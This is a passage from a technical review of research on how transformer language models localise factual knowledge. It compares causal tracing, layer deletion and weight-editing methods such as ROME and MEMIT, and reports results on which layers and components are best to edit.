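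Averaging would also make recall in deeper models depend on more layers, but the evidence for this is indirect. The loss covers all text, not just facts, and Liu and colleagues assumed the form of the equation without deriving it. Width and depth also tend to increase together in the Chinchilla models, which makes their effects harder to separate. The layers can't be mere copies of one another, because Allen-Zhu and Li found that storage capacity grows with the number of parameters, whether they come from width or depth. A deeper model probably does some averaging and also stores additional facts.

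### Redundant storage or storage elsewhere

Suppose a 40-layer model still recalls a set of facts after losing layers 21 to 38. The facts might be stored only in layers 5 to 15, which the deletion didn't touch. Or they might be stored twice, in layers 5 to 15 and in layers 25 to 35, so that the deletion destroyed one copy. The model would recall the facts in both cases, so this result can't distinguish between them.

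Deleting layers 5 to 15 instead should reveal the difference, since only the model with two copies would still contain the facts. But the later layers depend on the output of the early ones, so the model might fail to assemble the subject's name or process the question, and it would fail to recall the facts under either arrangement. As Gromov and colleagues point out, removing a shallow layer affects every layer after it, so one should expect more damage than from removing a deep layer, wherever the facts are stored. Greater sensitivity to losing shallow layers is therefore weak evidence that they store more knowledge.

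The same ambiguity affects comparisons across model sizes. If a larger model still recalled its facts after losing a greater share of its layers, those facts might be localised in a smaller share of the model, with the other layers serving other purposes. Or the larger model might store more copies of each fact, which would make its knowledge more distributed.

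## Editing facts as a test of localisation

Unlike deleting a layer, which removes everything the layer does, a good edit changes one fact and leaves the rest of the model alone. Early researchers on editing concluded that if changing the weights in one place replaced a fact, those weights had held it. Later experiments have largely undermined that conclusion.

### How ROME and MEMIT write a new fact

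ROME changes the second matrix, $W$, of one MLP block. This matrix turns the activations of the block's neurons into the block's output. Meng and colleagues treat it as a memory that returns a value vector when multiplied by a key vector, which consists of the activations of all the neurons in the block. To change the model's location for the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs a key $k_*$ that identifies the Space Needle and a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris".

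To get the key, ROME runs the model on 50 short random texts followed by "Space Needle" and averages the activations at the last token. To get the value, it adjusts the block's output at that token by gradient descent until the rest of the model predicts "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to the way the model continues "The Space Needle is a". ROME then replaces $W$ with

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

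Here $C$ describes which neurons tend to be active together in Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For another subject with key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda$ times $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k$, which is small if the two keys have little in common.

The change has rank one because it is the product of a single column and a single row. It can still alter almost every weight in the matrix, which has about 10 million weights in GPT-2 XL and 67 million in GPT-J. A successful edit is therefore at most evidence about which layers a fact depends on, but not about how many neurons.

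MEMIT, the method introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. For each fact, it first finds the vector that the subject's last token should have after the last of these layers. It then works through the layers in order. In GPT-J, which it edits at layers 3 to 8, the first layer supplies a sixth of the required change, the next a fifth of what is still missing, and so on, so that all six contribute about equally. The update to each layer's matrix is

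$$\Delta = R K_1^\top \left(C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top\right)^{-1}$$

where $K_1$ contains the keys of the new facts, $R$ the changes in output that this layer should supply, and $C_0$ a summary of the keys already in use. ROME forces the matrix to return the new value exactly, while MEMIT accepts small errors in exchange for disturbing older memories less.

Both methods worked well on CounterFact. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL almost always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and did so 96.4 per cent of the time when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4 per cent of the time, down from 78.1 per cent before editing. MEMIT wrote 10,000 facts into GPT-J with 98.9 per cent success on the edited prompts and 88.6 per cent on rewordings.

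### Why successful edits seemed to confirm tracing

Meng and colleagues used causal traces to choose where to edit, then checked the choice by applying ROME at other layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject. They carried over to new wordings most reliably around the 18th of the 48 layers, in the region where tracing had found the early site. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

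*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* reports similar checks in GPT-J. Editing attention or late MLP blocks, where tracing effects are low, gave considerably worse results than editing the MLP blocks in the range identified by tracing. Editing more layers within that range gave better results, but dividing a change among several matrices also makes each change smaller and less disruptive, so the improvement is not evidence that each fact was spread over those layers.

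These checks compare averages over many facts. Suppose tracing places one fact in layer 4 and another in layer 8, but both are easiest to edit in layer 6. The average traced layer then equals the average best layer for editing, even though knowing where tracing places a fact does not help to choose where to edit it.

### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

Hase and colleagues looked for a relationship at the level of single facts. They used ROME to edit each of their 652 GPT-J facts separately at nine of the model's 28 layers: 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. For each fact and layer, they compared the tracing effect with the success of the edit, which they defined as

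$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{edited}}(o^*) - P_{\text{original}}(o^*)}{1 - P_{\text{original}}(o^*)}$$

where $o^*$ is the new answer. An edit that raises the probability of "Paris" from 2 to 98 per cent scores 0.98. The tracing effect was the largest fraction of the lost probability that restoring five neighbouring MLP blocks could recover at any token.

If edits worked best where tracing locates a fact, edit success should rise with the tracing effect. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero.

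Hase and colleagues then found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, while the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent. The two together explained only 94.8 per cent.

The first of these figures overstates how informative the layer is. Edits worked almost equally well at every layer except the last, layer 28, so most of the variance probably comes from the contrast between that layer and the rest. Nearly all edits at the other layers succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to explain.

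Scores on reworded prompts are a better test, because the layer explains only 27.9 per cent of their variance, which leaves more for tracing to explain. Adding the tracing effect raised the explained variance to 30.3 per cent, so tracing was only slightly more useful here. The conclusion also held for a second set of facts, for wider tracing windows, and when Hase and colleagues located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them.

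### Four tasks closer to tracing

Replacing a fact may be the wrong task to compare with tracing, since tracing measures how a model recovers an answer it has already learned. Hase and colleagues therefore devised four other editing tasks. They tested each with ROME, MEMIT and two versions of constrained fine-tuning, which uses gradient descent to adjust the weights of one or five layers and limits the size of each change.

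The table uses one of their examples, a prompt for the country of the Autonomous University of Madrid. The ranges cover the four editing methods.

| Task | Aim of the edit | Variance explained by layer alone | Most that tracing adds (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement (original task) | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 68–95% | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gave when noise hid the subject | 7–75% | 1.5 |
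| Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 64–93% | 0.3 |
| Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 38–91% | 1.1 |
| Forcing | Make the model answer "Spain" although noise hides the subject | 35–70% | 3.2 |

For erasure, tracing added almost nothing with any of the four methods. This is especially surprising because finding where a model stores a fact might be expected to help in removing it, even if a new fact could be stored anywhere.

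Forcing is the editing task most similar to tracing because it uses the same noisy input and aims for the same answer. In this task, the link between tracing results and editing success was statistically significant, and it was clearest with fine-tuning. Hase and colleagues attribute the link to the noise, since changing only the target answer or the direction of the edit made little difference. The layer edited was still the best predictor of success, and always editing an early to middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

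They repeated the replacement and forcing tasks at 14 of the 48 layers in GPT-2 XL, the model in which Meng and colleagues had found that tracing and editing agree on average. Tracing again added at most about two percentage points.

### Why edits work away from the traced layer

One explanation is that the weights an engineer can edit to change a model's answer need not be in the same place where tracing finds information about that answer.

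Hase and colleagues also suggest that an edit can override information written elsewhere in the residual stream. Suppose that layers 16 to 20 normally add "Seattle" to the subject's vector. An edit at layer 6 can add a signal for "Paris" that outweighs their contribution, or change their input so that they no longer add "Seattle". An edit after layer 20 can outweigh what those layers have already written. ROME is well suited to this because it searches for the new value with all the later layers running, and so accounts for their contributions.

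Hase and colleagues' broader hypothesis is that many layers could store a given fact, and some of them happen to do so. This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle MLP layer could store any fact. Hase and colleagues were cautious about the idea because earlier work had found that arbitrarily reordering a transformer's layers badly damages the model, which suggests that it matters where information enters the residual stream.

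All of these explanations would hold even if every fact were sharply localised. A model could store the Space Needle's city in one layer, and a strong enough signal from another layer could still override it. Other layers could have room for the new fact without containing a copy of the old one. The mismatch between tracing and editing is therefore not evidence that models distribute their facts.

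Another possible explanation is that every layer holds part of every fact, so an edit to any layer reaches some of it. To test this, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. The choice of layer to edit explained 92.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 92.9 per cent. Edit success therefore depended little on the tracing effect, even for the facts that looked most localised. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit can disrupt any of several steps in recall. This also requires recall to involve several layers, but it doesn't require each layer to store part of the fact.

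### Good edits at random attention heads

If edits can override information from elsewhere, they should also work at places with no special connection to the behaviour. Wang and Veitch (2025) found an example of this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, which studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B using questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. An earlier method had used probes to select 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads and made its answers more truthful by adding a fixed vector to each selected head's output.

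With that method, editing the selected heads worked far better than editing random ones, which looked like good evidence of localisation. Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible change to a given set of heads. Optimised changes to the selected heads worked about as well as training all the heads' output matrices, but optimised changes to 16 random heads often worked just as well.

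They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five were each as effective as the full training, although probes had not identified any of them as informative about truthfulness. A very small edit in any of several unrelated places can therefore control a behaviour.

Truthfulness is a general tendency, and a single fact might depend more on where it is stored. But the result of any such test can depend on how well the edits are made. In this experiment, the selected heads' original advantage came partly from a weak editing method and disappeared when the edits improved. If engineers tuned their edits better in large models than in small ones, facts could seem less localised in the large models even if they were stored in the same way.

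### The right token and a good average layer

Tracing did help to identify which token and which type of component to edit. Hase and colleagues point out that it drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens. It also helped to establish the role of MLP blocks, but attention can have large tracing effects too, and editing experiments were needed to show that MLP blocks were the better place to edit. The evidence for the choice of token comes from averages, however, and Hase and colleagues note that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger.

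Newer experiments support this distinction between the token and the layer. Park and Jo used MEMIT to write 500 facts at once into LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, the diffusion models they had also traced. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, fairly well at its first token, and much less well after the subject. Edits succeeded across a broad range of layers. The best layers overlapped with those identified by tracing but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose where to edit by trying different layers.

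In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) examined how much is lost by editing every fact at the same layer instead of at its own best layer. They used a more stable version of ROME on GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Gemma3-12B. They edited each fact at every layer to find its best one, then compared the results with those from the best single layer for the whole dataset. The table gives the success rate on the edited prompts for three of their five datasets.

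| Model | Layer chosen | CounterFact | zsRE (short questions) | WikiBio (longer biographical texts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Best for each fact | 100% | 100% | 89.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | One fixed layer | 98.7% | 99.9% | 82.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | Best for each fact | 100% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B | One fixed layer | 99.95% | 96.7% | 99.1% |
| Gemma3-12B | Best for each fact | 100% | 99.97% | 93.0% |
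| Gemma3-12B | One fixed layer | 100% | 97.6% | 85.4% |

Editing one fixed layer worked nearly as well as choosing a layer separately for each fact, except on WikiBio in two of the models. This was despite the comparison favouring separate choices, since it used the best of many results for each fact. Several layers were often about equally good. The best layers were in different parts of the network in different models, but were mostly the same across datasets.

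Datta and colleagues infer that models do not spread editable knowledge evenly across their layers. A simpler reading is that editing some layers is an effective way to change an answer, wherever the model stores the fact. If editing the same layer works for nearly every fact, we cannot tell from that success where the model stores any particular one.

They also compared ways of finding a good layer without trying them all. Their own method selects the layer where the gradients for the old and new answers are most closely aligned. It usually chose better layers than causal tracing did, though tracing still beat random choice. Tracing can therefore help to choose a reasonable layer for a whole model, even though it gives little information about the best layer for each fact.

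Choosing layers separately for each input may help more in models that process images as well as text. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that switching from fixed layers chosen by tracing to layers chosen for each input raised one measure of generalisation in Gemma3 from 75.0 to 76.3 per cent, but lowered another from 93.3 to 91.1 per cent. The benefit is therefore small and uncertain.

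### Edits aimed at the lookup of a fact

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) make the best case for using localisation to guide editing. They argue that methods such as causal tracing, which measure effects on the output, tend to select the components that extract an answer and format it. Editing those components may stop the model from giving the answer to one kind of prompt but leave the knowledge available to others. They therefore tried editing the earlier MLP blocks that look up the fact.

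Their main test used athletes who play basketball, baseball or American football. They trained probes at each layer of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to identify an athlete's sport from the model's internal activity. They selected the MLP blocks in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest, because those blocks seemed to be adding the information. For CounterFact, where the answers are too varied for such probes, they first found the components that contribute directly to the answer, then the MLP blocks that affect the answer through those components.

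Guo and colleagues changed the sports associated with 16 or 64 athletes by fine-tuning only the selected components. For comparison, they fine-tuned the whole model, and also components with the same number of parameters chosen by tracing or at random. They then checked whether the old answer could still be retrieved in other ways.

Only the edits to the lookup blocks carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where they beat the other methods by more than 40 per cent in choosing the new sport. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the original sports of half the athletes and asked about the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63 per cent of the supposedly removed information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup blocks. Probes showed that the tracing-guided edits left the original sport almost fully readable in the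 early layers.

This is compatible with the results of Hase and colleagues, who mostly measured whether a new answer appears, which an edit in any of many places can achieve. Location seems to matter for the harder task of removing every route by which the model can produce the old answer. Guo and colleagues selected components for a whole group of facts, so they did not test whether each fact has its own best location.

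The results suggest that different kinds of question draw on the same lookup blocks. If the model had many independent copies of an athlete's sport elsewhere, the old answer should have returned more often. But the lookup blocks come early, so changing them could affect every later use of the athlete's name even if some of the knowledge is stored further on. The advantage was also smaller in a task that changed the sport of every athlete in one discipline, where most methods did about equally well.

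### Editing in larger and newer models

The largest model Hase and colleagues tested was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and they warned that their conclusions might not apply to larger models, whose behaviour can change abruptly with size. Datta and colleagues extended the evidence to 12 billion parameters. They also cited a later thesis by Hase that found the same weak link between tracing and editing in more models.

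Models can also be compared by the layers that engineers choose to edit. The table combines the settings from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) and *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024). It numbers layers from 0, so layer 5 in GPT-J is the one Hase and colleagues call layer 6.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Range for MEMIT | Share of layers | Layer for single-layer edits | Relative depth |
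|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 48 | 13–17 | 10% | 17 | 35% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 28 | 3–8 | 21% | 5 | 18% |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 32 | 4–8 | 16% | 5 | 16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 32 | – | – | 1 | 3% |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 44 | 6–10 | 11% | – | – |

The number of layers in the MEMIT range hardly changes between models, so the range's share of a model depends mainly on the model's depth. GPT-2 XL and GPT-NeoX have similar shares, although GPT-NeoX has 13 times as many parameters. Researchers chose the ranges partly from traces and partly by following earlier work, so the shares don't measure how many layers hold a fact. The best single layer is earlier in the newer models, but model size is unlikely to be the cause, because Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B differ greatly and are almost the same size.

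Editing results show no clear trend either. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* reports that, after 10,000 edits to GPT-NeoX, the success rate was 97.2 per cent on the edited prompts and 82.2 per cent on rewordings, both somewhat lower than in GPT-J. Facts in GPT-NeoX, the larger model, might be harder to replace because they have more routes to the output. But the two experiments also used different numbers of layers and different settings.

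Editing methods also work less well when they make many edits. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* found that most scores for Llama-3 fell as the number of simultaneous edits rose from 16 to 4,096, with the most damage to neighbouring facts. *ALOE* (2026) reports that ROME and MEMIT lost almost all their effectiveness on CounterFact over long sequences of edits to Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. This interference is only limited evidence that facts share weights, because each edit changes a whole matrix and would cause some interference anyway.

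*ALOE* also found large differences between models of similar size. AlphaEdit, a newer method, was competitive on Llama-2-7B, but on Llama-3.1-8B it preserved much less of the model's behaviour on unrelated prompts. It was also less effective on Qwen3-8B.

The tests that Guo and colleagues used could provide better evidence about the effect of model size, because they detect what remains of the old fact. But the three models they tested are similar in size, and they report mainly averages over all three. Repeating the tests on models of several sizes from one family would show whether the old answer returns more often in larger models after equally thorough edits to the lookup blocks. If it did, that would suggest that larger models store knowledge more redundantly, provided that the researchers had found the lookup blocks equally well at every size.
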